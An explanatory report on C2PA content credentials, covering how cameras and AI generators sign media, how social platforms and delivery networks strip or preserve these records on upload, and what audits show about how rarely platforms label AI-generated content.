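# Why platforms adopt or ignore content provenance credentials

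## What content credentials are and who must act for them to work

A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of where an image, video or audio file came from and how it has changed since. It is usually stored inside the file. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body under the Linux Foundation, and the standard is also called C2PA. The current version is 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). A credential should help people find out who created a file, whether AI was involved, and whether anyone has edited it.

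Several companies have to act for those answers to reach the public. The camera maker or AI company has to sign the file, and the editing software has to carry the record forward. After that, whether people see the record depends mostly on the platform where they come across the file, such as a social network, search engine or news site. The platform decides whether to read the record and show it. The standard itself doesn't require anyone to take part, because C2PA designed it to be opt-in.

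### Origins of the standard

The standard grew out of two projects. Adobe had led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes provenance tools, since 2019, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin. C2PA formed in 2021 to join the two efforts, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts. AgentWiki lists the founding members as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic. Of these, only Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, ran a large social network. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon did not join the steering committee until 2024, according to Adobe's blog post *Authenticity in the age of AI* (September 2024).

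C2PA released version 1.0 of its specification in January 2022, according to its slides for the web-standards body W3C (C2PA, 2024). In 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first camera with built-in credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, added live video and plain text. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, dates version 2.4 to April 2026. C2PA submitted the specification to the International Organization for Standardization for fast-track approval in 2024, but the 2026 analysis still describes the specification as an industry effort and not an international standard.

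How far the standard has spread depends on what is counted. C2PA (2026) reported in its fifth-anniversary announcement that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of content credentials. AgentWiki gives the same number as the membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which is much weaker evidence of use, since an organisation can be a member without signing or reading any files. A stricter measure is C2PA's conformance programme, which assesses products against the specification. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. That is surely an undercount, because companies may implement the standard without going through the programme, and others are waiting to be assessed.

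### How a photograph and an AI image get their credentials

When a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera writes a set of statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. In an example from version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), these include details of the camera, the GPS location, a thumbnail and a hash. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from the bytes of a file. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so storing the photograph's hash in the record ties the record to that exact file. This tie is called the hard binding.

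The camera then lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a certificate authority identifies the key's holder. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check which site they have reached. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG.

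Most of a credential's contents are optional. C2PA (2025), in a white paper answering common objections, lists 20 standard assertions, of which only two are compulsory: the hard binding and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". A camera working offline also cannot fetch a trusted time-stamp, which an outside authority issues over the internet as evidence that the file existed at a given moment. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops validating when the camera's certificate expires. Someone can add one later, but only before the certificate expires.

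An AI image gets its manifest in much the same way, except that the generator signs it. (In this report, a generator is an AI system that makes media or the company that runs it.) The software records that the file is new, adds an assertion that AI made it, logs the tool and the time, then signs the manifest and embeds it. The most important entry for a platform is the digital source type, a field in the list of actions. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a video generated by a model from a text prompt, where the field's value is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a code from the press-standards body IPTC. A camera fills in the same field with a different value, so software that can read one file can read the other.

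At the newspaper, the picture desk crops the photograph and darkens its corners. These edits change the file's bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard then writes a second manifest with a new hash. This manifest records both edits and lists the original photograph as an ingredient, the standard's term for any file or input used to make the current one. The camera's manifest stays in the file along with the new one.

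In this case, the original is a "parent" ingredient. A clip inside a longer video is a "component", and the prompt behind an AI image is an "input". If a designer places the AI image in a poster, the image becomes a component of the poster, so a platform looking for AI material has reason to read the ingredients as well as the newest manifest.

Someone reading the published photograph's record can still check the camera's signature, but can't check the camera's hash against the image, because the uncropped pixels are gone. The newspaper's editing software did that check when it imported the original and recorded the result, so the reader has to trust the software for that step. If the desk had used a tool without C2PA support, the record would have a gap. A later signer could start a new credential, but the reader would then have to trust that signer instead of the camera.

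### What a platform reads, and what a valid signature proves

Both files are now uploaded to a social network. Platforms commonly make smaller or more compressed copies of what they receive. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that any re-encoding breaks the hard binding, even if the picture looks the same. The manifest often disappears too. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) found that every conversion it tested with a common video tool removed the credentials from AI-generated clips.

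A platform that wants the information therefore has to read it before converting the file. Developers of an add-on for Drupal, a free system for running websites, found that Drupal was shrinking large images during upload and deleting the manifest before the add-on could read it. According to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026), the fix was to keep a temporary copy of the original for checking. The shrunken image that visitors see still has no manifest.

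To check a file, the software finds the newest manifest and verifies its signature, certificate and any time-stamp. It also goes through the assertions and ingredients, and recomputes the file's hash to compare it with the stored one. C2PA calls the possible good results "valid" and "trusted". Valid means that the record and the file are intact. Trusted means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list, the list of certificate authorities whose signatures a C2PA checker accepts. The other common result is that the checker finds no credential.

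So a trusted result establishes who signed and that nothing under the signature and the hash has changed since, although Golaszewski's team found ways around both guarantees, and a manifest may exclude some parts of a file from its hash. The signer is usually a company and often not the party a reader would care about. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft specification for naming people in credentials, explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the hardware or software that made the credential. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA removed personal and organisational identity from the core standard and left it to a separate working group, according to Quinn (2025), in a presentation for IPTC. The news photograph therefore ordinarily carries the camera maker's assurance that one of its cameras took the picture, and naming the photographer requires an add-on.

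Not everyone accepts that C2PA's list should decide whom to trust. In September 2026, Apple published the design of Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. It signs pixel data at the sensor, then Apple's cloud finishes the picture and signs it with Apple's own signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes this as shifting trust away from C2PA.

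C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether content is true. A signer can be wrong or lie, and a manifest that attributes an AI image to a human author will pass every cryptographic check if the signature is valid. An accurate credential can also mislead. When Apple's design came out, developers objected that someone could photograph a screen showing a fake image, and the camera would sign a real photograph of the fake. Golaszewski and colleagues describe what C2PA provides as "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity", which seems right.

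Guidance differs on how to treat a file without a credential. C2PA advises caution. NSA and its partners hold that a missing credential should not by itself make a file less trustworthy, since people may withhold information for privacy or may lack the technology. The second view is sounder as long as ordinary uploading can delete a credential, because a genuine photograph can then lack one just as a fake can.

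### Watermarks, fingerprints and detectors

Suppose the social network has published a compressed copy of the news photograph without its manifest. The manifest may still exist elsewhere, and the standard includes a way to find it, called a soft binding. A soft binding matches the picture or sound rather than the exact bytes, as a hard binding does. There are two kinds of soft binding.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can read but people can't perceive. It has room for very little data, so here it holds an identifier that software looks up in an online store of manifests. A fingerprint is a compact description of how an image looks or how audio sounds, and it adds nothing to the file. Software can recompute it from any copy and search a database for a near match, as song-recognition apps do. Near matches can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person look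 at the results. A forger may remove a watermark or copy it onto another picture. As a safeguard, a signer can store the original's fingerprint in the manifest, and after the lookup, software can compare it with the fingerprint of the file being checked. C2PA calls a credential with such a backup "durable".

C2PA illustrates the idea with an invented case. Alice, a photojournalist, licenses a signed photograph to a publisher, which stores a copy of the manifest in a repository run by a group of news companies. The photograph spreads to a social network that doesn't support C2PA and shows it at a different size. Charlie, a reader there, submits it to a lookup service through a browser plug-in, gets back a page of matching images, picks out the right one by eye and opens its record. This is technically possible without the platform's help, but it requires a repository that somebody pays for,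 a publisher that deposited the manifest, and a reader who, unlike most, has the right plug-in and is curious enough to use it.

In a content credentials system, a watermark or fingerprint points to the history stored in a credential but does not contain that history. A generator can also watermark an image without creating a credential for the mark to point to, in which case the mark may show little more than that the generator made the image.

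A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it, without relying on any mark or record. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. NSA and its partners expect detection to stay necessary because many people who make or share media will not disclose its origin. They also call it a passive approach and a "cat and mouse game", because generators keep changing. A detector can't identify the news photograph's camera, edits or signer.

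### AI labels and credential displays

Once a platform has read a credential, it can use it in two ways. It can put an AI label on the post, a notice to viewers that AI made or altered the content, or it can offer a credential display, which lets viewers open the record itself. A label needs only the source type field, so the platform can discard everything else. For example, when a trusted credential indicates AI, the Drupal add-on suggests a disclosure to the site's editor, who accepts or dismisses it, and visitors may see the resulting notice without seeing the credential.

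Where a platform displays credentials, viewers typically click a small "Cr" icon on the image to see the signer, the date, the tool and any recorded use of AI. C2PA says LinkedIn, YouTube and DVIDS, the US Department of Defense's media library, show credentials. Elsewhere, viewers can upload a file to a free checking site, verify.contentauthenticity.org, but it will find no credentials in a copy saved from a platform that removed the manifest. Sony recently added a way for photographers to share a photograph's verification result as a web report through its Camera Verify service, as reported by Pageau (2026) in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*.

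A platform that labels only AI content will mark an AI image but add no label to a news photograph. The photograph will then look the same as an unsigned one, even if the camera maker and the newspaper both signed it carefully.

In Adobe's summary that September, the public promises of 2024 divided along this line. (Adobe leads the Content Authenticity Initiative and had an interest in presenting them as progress.) TikTok promised to label AI-generated uploads that arrive with credentials, and Meta backed credentials as part of its effort to identify and label AI content on its platforms. Google planned to use them in Search to tell people when AI had created or edited an image, and to build them into its advertising systems. It was also "exploring" ways to give YouTube viewers information about footage from a camera. Only LinkedIn said it would prominently display the credentials themselves.

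## What happens to a credential when a file is uploaded

All of these promises depend on software that reads the manifest in the short time between a file's arrival and its first conversion, because few manifests survive that conversion. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still listed "most upload paths" among the things that strip credentials.

### From upload to download

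The cropped news photograph carries the camera's manifest and the newspaper's. If someone saves it and posts it from a phone, the phone or the app may shrink the picture before sending it, and then the platform never receives a manifest. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit by Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, found that whether a platform labelled an AI file depended partly on the device that uploaded it. Losing the manifest before upload could explain that result.

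If the file arrives intact, the platform briefly holds the same bytes that the newspaper signed. Its software reads the file's format and dimensions and scans for malware and banned material. This is the best time to check the credential, because the hash still matches. IPTC (2026) reports that TikTok looks for manifests on upload. But C2PA warns that attackers may target the checking software, for example with ingredients that refer to one another in an endless loop.

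The platform then makes the copies that people will see. For a photograph, software decodes the JPEG into a grid of pixels, shrinks it, compresses it again and writes a new file. Unless a developer has set the software to copy metadata, the new file may contain only the picture. The manifest is usually lost at this step, and the platform may not notice. *Implement Content Credentials (C2PA) Without Breaking Your Pipeline*, a practitioner's guide, warns that resizers and thumbnail makers strip metadata by default and report success.

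Copying the old manifest into the new file wouldn't solve the problem. *Origin Lens* (2026) describes the hard binding as a hash, typically SHA-256, of all the file's bytes except the manifest itself. Shrinking or recompressing the picture changes those bytes. A checker would find the newspaper's signature valid, because the signed record is unchanged, but it would report a failed check because the hash in that record doesn't match the picture. For the newspaper, this is arguably worse than having no credential, because an honest photograph would look tampered with.

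Video goes through more conversions. Meta processes over a billion video uploads a day and makes several encodings of each, which can differ in resolution, frame rate, quality and compression method. The viewer's app switches between encodings as the connection speeds up or slows down, so it may never receive one complete file to check against a single hash.

C2PA provides for this by letting a signer hash each short fragment of the video, combine the hashes in pairs and repeat until one hash remains, a structure known as a Merkle tree. The app can then check each fragment as it arrives. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (2024) describes a scheme in which the same manifest accompanies every track and contains a row of hashes for each, so one signature can cover the whole set of encodings. But somebody has to sign after the encodings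 exist, and the person who uploaded the video can't do that.

Finally, the platform stores its copies and passes them to a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers around the world that keep files close to viewers. CDNs often resize images or convert them to another format, which can remove a manifest that survived the platform's own software. Anyone who saves the picture gets one of the CDN's copies. The platform may have kept the signed original, but the public can't access it.

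### Why platforms were already removing metadata

Photographers were complaining about platforms deleting photo metadata years before C2PA existed. In 2013, an IPTC survey found that Facebook, Twitter and Flickr deleted identifying data at various points during upload and download, according to infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013). The lost data often included the copyright owner's name.

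IPTC tested 15 sites in 2016, and ten removed at least some metadata from downloaded images. According to IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos*, in some cases a site removed the metadata only when it rescaled the image. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suspected that the sites' quality testers might not know about this.

Companies that remove metadata on purpose have decent reasons. Metadata adds bytes to every copy, which slows loading and uses bandwidth, and it can make up a large share of a thumbnail's file size. In *About Metawatch*, even IPTC, which campaigns for keeping metadata, accepts this reason for smaller images. The other reason is privacy. A phone can write GPS coordinates into a photograph, and people who post pictures taken at home may not realise that the file reveals their address. Deleting all metadata is a simple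 way to protect them. *Provenance Without Surveillance*, by three Meta employees (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), raises a similar worry about provenance records, which can expose a person's identity, device and way of working.

A platform may strip credentials without having decided to. Its software was already deleting metadata before manifests existed, and a manifest is a kind of metadata.

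Removing only the location from a photograph can invalidate its credential, because the hard binding can cover ordinary metadata, including the GPS field, as well as pixels. A signer can exclude such fields from the binding, but then, as Golaszewski and colleagues point out, the credential no longer shows whether someone has changed them. If the location is in the manifest, C2PA allows redaction, but whoever redacts it has to add a new signed manifest that records the removal. A platform that wants to keep the credential and hide the location may therefore have to become a signer. IPTC notes that not all tools implement redaction well yet.

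### What a platform can do, and what it costs

Apart from ignoring a manifest, the simplest option for a platform is to read it, save a note for moderators, and discard it. With little extra work, the platform can also use that note to put an AI label on the post. Either way, it has to run a checker on every upload, store a small result for each post, and keep the software up to date with the trust list and new versions of the standard. It doesn't need a signing key. However, viewers can't examine the manifest, and anyone who downloads the file gets a copy without it.

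Keeping the original manifest on the platform's servers takes more storage, though probably not much. If each of Meta's billion daily videos averaged ten megabytes and came with a 50-kilobyte manifest (both sizes are assumptions), the manifests would take up 50 terabytes a day, or 0.5% of the space for the videos themselves. Many uploads have no manifest, which would lower the total.

Sending the manifest to viewers matters more. The same manifest would make the download of a 100-kilobyte web image 50% larger. For such cases, C2PA allows a company to compress the manifest. The company can also replace the embedded manifest with a web address from which software can fetch it.

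LinkedIn shows viewers the credential, but IPTC found that the image file it displays has no manifest. Viewers therefore can't check the file with an independent tool and have to trust LinkedIn's result. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, recommends that platforms let users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools.

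A platform can also re-sign each copy. It treats resizing as an edit, like the picture desk's crop, and adds a new manifest so that viewers can check the file they have. *AMP* (2020), a forerunner of C2PA, already named social media platforms among the possible signers.

How much work re-signing would take is uncertain. IPTC tells publishers to sign every size of an image that their systems produce. C2PA advises creating manifests as rarely as possible, because doing so is "not a lightweight operation" and may involve calls to online services, but it gives no figures. At a billion videos a day, Meta would need an average of about 11,600 signatures a second if one manifest covered all encodings of a video, or about 58,000 if each of five encodings had its own. These rough estimates leave out photographs. Still, Meta already runs its video tools tens of billions of times a day, and compressing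 video takes far more computation than hashing it, so processing alone seems unlikely to rule out re-signing.

Protecting the keys is harder. A social network would sign strangers' files automatically, all day. An attacker who stole the key or tricked the signing service could put the platform's signature on anything, and software that checks credentials would accept it as valid. C2PA recommends protecting keys with hardware or cloud services built for that purpose, and revoking a key when its owner suspects it has been compromised.

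The platform would also want checkers to recognise its signature. The usual route is the conformance programme, which has a queue. By mid-May 2026, over 120 companies had expressed interest to C2PA, in addition to those that had already passed. IPTC estimates that the certificates publishers use to sign their identity cost hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of a newsroom's costs to come from fitting signing into its production system.

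The remaining option is to let the manifest be lost and recover it later through a soft binding. C2PA gives the example of a broadcaster whose older equipment drops manifests. The broadcaster adds a watermark before that stage and reads it afterwards to find the manifest in its own records. It then gives the video a new manifest that includes the original as an ingredient and records the gap. A social network could do the same around its own encoding system.

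Meta's *Video Invisible Watermarking at Scale* (2025) gives some idea of how much bandwidth and computing power watermarking needs, although the uses Meta describes, such as identifying who posted a video first, don't include recovering manifests. Meta's first version raised the bitrate by around 20%, so viewers would have needed more bandwidth for the same video. Engineers cut most of that increase by choosing more carefully which frames to watermark. The software also ran less than half as fast on ordinary processors as on graphics chips until they tuned it to within 5% of the graphics chips' speed.

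According to Meta, such watermarks typically hold more than 64 bits, which is ample for an identifier. But the audio watermark in a system from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds 16 bits, so it can distinguish only 65,536 manifests, far too few for a social network.

Somebody also has to run the database, which IPTC warns can be costly to maintain. Checkers have to query every watermarking system on C2PA's list, because the systems are proprietary and there is no common way to read them. An open watermark could identify which company to ask, but C2PA has not yet added this to the standard. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints have significant scaling costs and are better suited to manual investigation. They favour watermarks that lead back to a signed manifest, but call for more research on how to run the databases.

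### Delivery networks that keep credentials

Cloudflare, which runs a large CDN, already re-signs images. In February 2025 it added a setting to its image service that preserves credentials. Allen's *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images* describes how this works for a Nikon photograph of 8,256 by 5,504 pixels. Cloudflare shrinks the photograph to 800 by 533, leaves Nikon's manifest unchanged, and adds its own manifest recording both sizes. To do this, Cloudflare had to get a certificate from the certificate authority DigiCert and join a trust list. Anyone who saves the smaller image can check its credentials, which isn't possible with the copy from LinkedIn.

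The headline of PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) greatly overstates the change, because the 20% is Cloudflare's reach and customers have to turn on the setting that preserves credentials. When it is off, Cloudflare always discards existing credentials, according to its *Preserve Content Credentials* documentation. IPTC says publishers can also configure most other delivery networks to leave metadata alone.

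Few news publishers seem to have working credentials on their sites. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly scan of news sites, analysed 7,350 images from 477 publishers at the start of November 2026. It found manifests in about 40 of the images (0.54%). This figure doesn't show how many manifests the sites stripped, because IPTC can't easily tell a stripped image from one that never had a manifest, and probably few publishers sign their pictures.

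But older kinds of metadata are also scarce. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata, against 80% in a 2018 survey by the company IMATAG. The newer scan looked only at the main photograph in each article, which IPTC considers the image most likely to keep its metadata, so the apparent decline is hard to attribute to sampling. A publisher can fix this if it wants to. USA Today had credit information on none of its sampled images in 2019 and on 95% in September 2026.

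### Generators and platforms that use different fields

Even a file that arrives intact may get no label if the platform looks for the AI mark somewhere other than where the generator wrote it. OpenAI and Google put this mark, the digital source type, in a C2PA manifest. Meta AI puts it in IPTC photo metadata, an older set of unsigned fields that anyone can edit.

IPTC used the results of Indicator's audit to work out which fields each platform seemed to read. Instagram appeared to read IPTC photo metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's, which follow a different version of C2PA and use more complex assertions. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for the best result, at 67% of the test files, though LinkedIn missed Meta's files.

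Meta's own account is different. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025) says that Meta labels content using signals from IPTC metadata, C2PA and known watermarks. Both accounts could be right if Meta's software reads only some versions of C2PA, or if Instagram works differently from Facebook. Indicator's audit is the better evidence for Instagram in March 2026 because Indicator posted files and saw what happened to them.

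More recent documents are consistent with the findings on LinkedIn and TikTok. IPTC's July 2026 guidance still describes LinkedIn as showing credentials and TikTok as checking for manifests, and C2PA says TikTok joined its steering committee that month. Meta has been on the committee since 2024, but Indicator found that Meta AI did not seem to add C2PA manifests to its images and videos.

Watermarks are adding to the confusion because a platform would need the right reader for each one. AInauten's *Meta made its own AI detection system*, a brief news summary, reports that Meta has introduced a watermark called Content Seal for images from its new Muse models. OpenAI has announced that it will use Google's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA.

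IPTC advises generators to write the digital source type in both the manifest and a separate metadata field, which should take little effort. Some copies would still lose one of the two. For example, Cloudflare says that when credential preservation is on, its default setting keeps only the manifest and a copyright tag. That setting therefore removes the field Meta AI uses.

In July 2026, C2PA published an implementation guide on marking AI content. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) explains that the digital source type is the primary signal of AI use, so platforms can check that field first. But signers can also attach it to individual edits and mark the region that AI changed. If AI fills in part of a real photograph, the value is "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", and software that looks only for the value for fully generated images will miss it. The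 guide also covers a new assertion that can record which model made the content and how closely people oversaw it. Platforms will have to update their software to read this assertion, and Pinterest's difficulty with Google's manifests suggests that some will be slow.

The guide covers what signers should write in a manifest, so it doesn't help when a platform deletes the manifest. The companion deployment guidance advises organisations to choose tools that preserve credentials and to avoid screenshotting a file or re-exporting it through software that removes metadata, but people who post on social networks can't choose the platform's software.

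## How often platforms label what they could label

Researchers measure labelling in two ways. Some make AI images and videos with generators that mark their output, post the files, and check whether a label appears. This tests whether a platform acts on the mark. Others collect posts already on a platform, judge which ones are AI-made, and count the labels, which shows how much AI content viewers see without a label, whatever the cause.

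Labelling rates vary widely. In a March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled two-thirds of the files. In a large 2025 sample of AI posts on TikTok, the platform itself had labelled little more than 1%. None of these audits included a signed photograph from a camera, so they don't show how platforms treat credentials on genuine pictures.

### Tests with marked files

*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a test using one video made with Sora, OpenAI's video app. Reporters confirmed that the file carried a credential from OpenAI, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content," without mentioning AI, and appeared in the video's description, which people see only if they click through. All eight platforms removed the credential, and none let viewers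 open it.

This test is good evidence about stripping, because the reporters checked the file first and got the same result on every platform. It is weaker evidence about labelling, because one video can't give a rate and most of the eight platforms hadn't promised to label it. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had said so only for images. X had left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard.

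In the same month, Indicator published a much larger audit. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | One Sora video, October 2025 | 516-post audit, October 2025 | Second audit, March 2026 |
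|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | No label | 55% | 67% |
| LinkedIn | No label | Below Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | Notice in the description | Below Pinterest | About 50% |
| TikTok | No label | Only output from its own tool | About 33% |
| Instagram | No label | Below Pinterest | 15 of 105 images (14%) |
| Facebook, Snapchat, X | No label | Not tested | Not tested |

Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. Part of the improvement came from Google's generators, which had started to add C2PA metadata more consistently and so gave the platforms more to read. But the platforms also got better at labelling. IPTC reports that in March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Five months earlier, the Post's OpenAI video had received no label on LinkedIn or Pinterest.

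LinkedIn missed only Meta's files and Pinterest missed only Google's, so their misses were not random. If a third of the test files came from each of OpenAI, Google and Meta, both platforms would score 67%. The score depends heavily on which generators the auditor picks. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100% on OpenAI's files alone, while Pinterest would have scored zero on Google's alone.

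If Instagram's 105 images also came in equal parts from the three companies, about 35 were from Meta AI, which belongs to Instagram's parent company. Instagram labelled 15 images in total, so it would have missed more than half of the Meta AI images.

These rates overstate how often AI content gets a label in ordinary use. Indicator chose three companies that mark their output in some form, but other generators add no mark, and someone who wants to deceive people can remove the mark before posting. Suppose, hypothetically, that LinkedIn can read a mark on half of the AI files people upload. Even if it labelled all of those, the other half would go unlabelled unless the creator disclosed them or a detector flagged them.

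The rates can understate how well platforms use credentials, though, because the generator is sometimes at fault for a missing label. For example, Meta is partly responsible for LinkedIn's misses because Meta's files had no C2PA manifest.

A Sora video may lack a credential before it reaches a platform, so an auditor could easily blame the wrong company. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that Sora's download button kept the credential, while right-clicking on the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without one. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, by a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a different pattern, in which a file had C2PA metadata only if the user downloaded it without the visible watermark. The version of Sora for software developers added neither a watermark nor a credential, according to The Washington Post. Auditors need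 to check each file before upload, as the Post did, or they can't tell a platform that ignored a credential from one that never received it.

A missing label doesn't prove that the platform failed to read the file's credentials. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Outsiders can't check whether this is true.

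The companies have said little in reply. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record about the October audit, but on background they did not dispute the findings and said that AI labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't answer Indicator. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told the Post, "We recognize adoption will take time and this work is ongoing." Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to the Post, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

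Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, asked companies with genuine technical problems to explain those problems so that others could help. None of the public replies describes such a problem.

Indicator's March audit is still the best evidence on how several platforms treat marked files, but it is nearly nine months old, and at least YouTube and Meta have announced changes since. Indicator's August 2026 audit covered detection tools.

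### Labels on posts already in circulation

Unlike auditors, people who post AI content often edit clips together, add captions, and copy videos from other accounts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examines what viewers find when they search TikTok and Instagram. The researchers work with AI Forensics, a group that investigates online platforms.

In June 2025, researchers collected the top 30 results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged whether each post contained AI imagery, without seeing its labels or hashtags. After an initial trial, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those cases by discussion. They probably missed some AI posts, since people can mistake a good fake for a real image.

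About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The study reports that 58% of these posts had no label or disclosure on 16 June, and 41% had none on 26 June. The 41% is probably the labelled share, reported by mistake as the unlabelled share. The study's country figures for 26 June add up to labelled shares of 62% in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland. Weighting these by the number of AI posts in each country gives 41% labelled and 59% unlabelled. If so, the unlabelled share barely changed between the two dates.

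On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of which had a label. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the result doesn't contradict the low score in Indicator's audits.

Creators had added the label themselves on all but one of the labelled TikTok videos. TikTok's policy was to automatically label uploads that arrived with content credentials, so either very few of these videos still had credentials or TikTok was not acting on the ones it received. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they didn't have the files that creators had uploaded.

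A YouTube channel that specialises in AI-generated explosions posted a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast and disclosed that it was synthetic. Someone then posted the clip on TikTok as real footage from Iran. The copy had no label and reached the top 30 results for #trump. YouTube's notice was part of its page, so it wasn't copied with the clip. A credential in the file could in principle have carried the disclosure to TikTok, if YouTube had kept it in the copies it served and TikTok had read it.

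In a larger study, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk, apparently with considerable automation. Over their whole history, the accounts had published 43,798 posts with more than 4.5 billion views. Only 9,898 of those posts date from the month of monitoring, 13 August to 13 September 2025.

The researchers' breakdown of labels covers 25,150 posts:

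| Label or disclosure | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator used TikTok's label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator mentioned AI in the description or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok added the label | 347 | 1.4% |
| TikTok's internal data apparently marked the post as not AI | 293 | 1.2% |

The 1.4% is slightly unfair to TikTok because it includes posts that creators had already labelled, which TikTok had no need to label. Without those posts, TikTok's share is 347 of 17,520, or 2%. The study also estimates that TikTok's detection is 95% accurate. It is hard to see how this follows from the table, in which TikTok seems to have wrongly cleared nearly as many posts as it labelled.

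Only 10% of creators labelled all their posts, about 30% labelled none, and the rest labelled some. A platform that relies on creators to label their posts will therefore leave many unlabelled, even when most creators are willing to disclose sometimes.

The sample doesn't represent TikTok as a whole, because the researchers found the accounts by training the feed of an Italy-based TikTok account to show them AI videos. But these accounts posted AI content constantly, often dozens of times a month, so they should have been among the easier ones for TikTok to identify. According to Inside Telecom's *Gen-AI Content with Radical Anti-Immigration Themes Spread on TikTok*, the company called the findings "unsubstantiated". IBTimes UK's *TikTok's AI Videos Reach Billions* quotes a statement, taken from the Guardian, that TikTok removes harmful AI content and invests in "industry-leading AI-labelling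 technologies". The statement gives no competing figure for the share of AI posts with a label.

TikTok publishes a running total of the content it has labelled, which had reached 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and over 3 billion items by July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). Without the number of AI posts that went unlabelled, these totals can't show whether labelling is improving or AI content is simply growing. C2PA also attributes the 3 billion to credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools together, so the total doesn't show how many labels came from credentials.

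Labels may be rarest where they would help most. In October 2025, Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking non-profit, and its partners sampled posts on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, taking 500 per platform in each country. They gave widely viewed posts a greater chance of selection, so the sample reflects what people see. Professional fact-checkers then looked for misinformation. AI imagery appeared in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube.

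Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation across all the platforms had a visible label, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. The summary splits this into 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook and 0.9% on YouTube. These add up to almost exactly the total, so they look like each platform's contribution to the 16.5% rather than its own labelling rate. They probably don't show that YouTube labels under 1% of such videos. The researchers saw no labels on AI misinformation on Instagram or X, and found no AI misinformation on LinkedIn.

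*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports the most recent large count, a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble flagged about one ad file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. Resemble sells detection software, so it benefits from finding undisclosed AI, and some of its flags may be mistakes. Even if half the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be about 0.1%.

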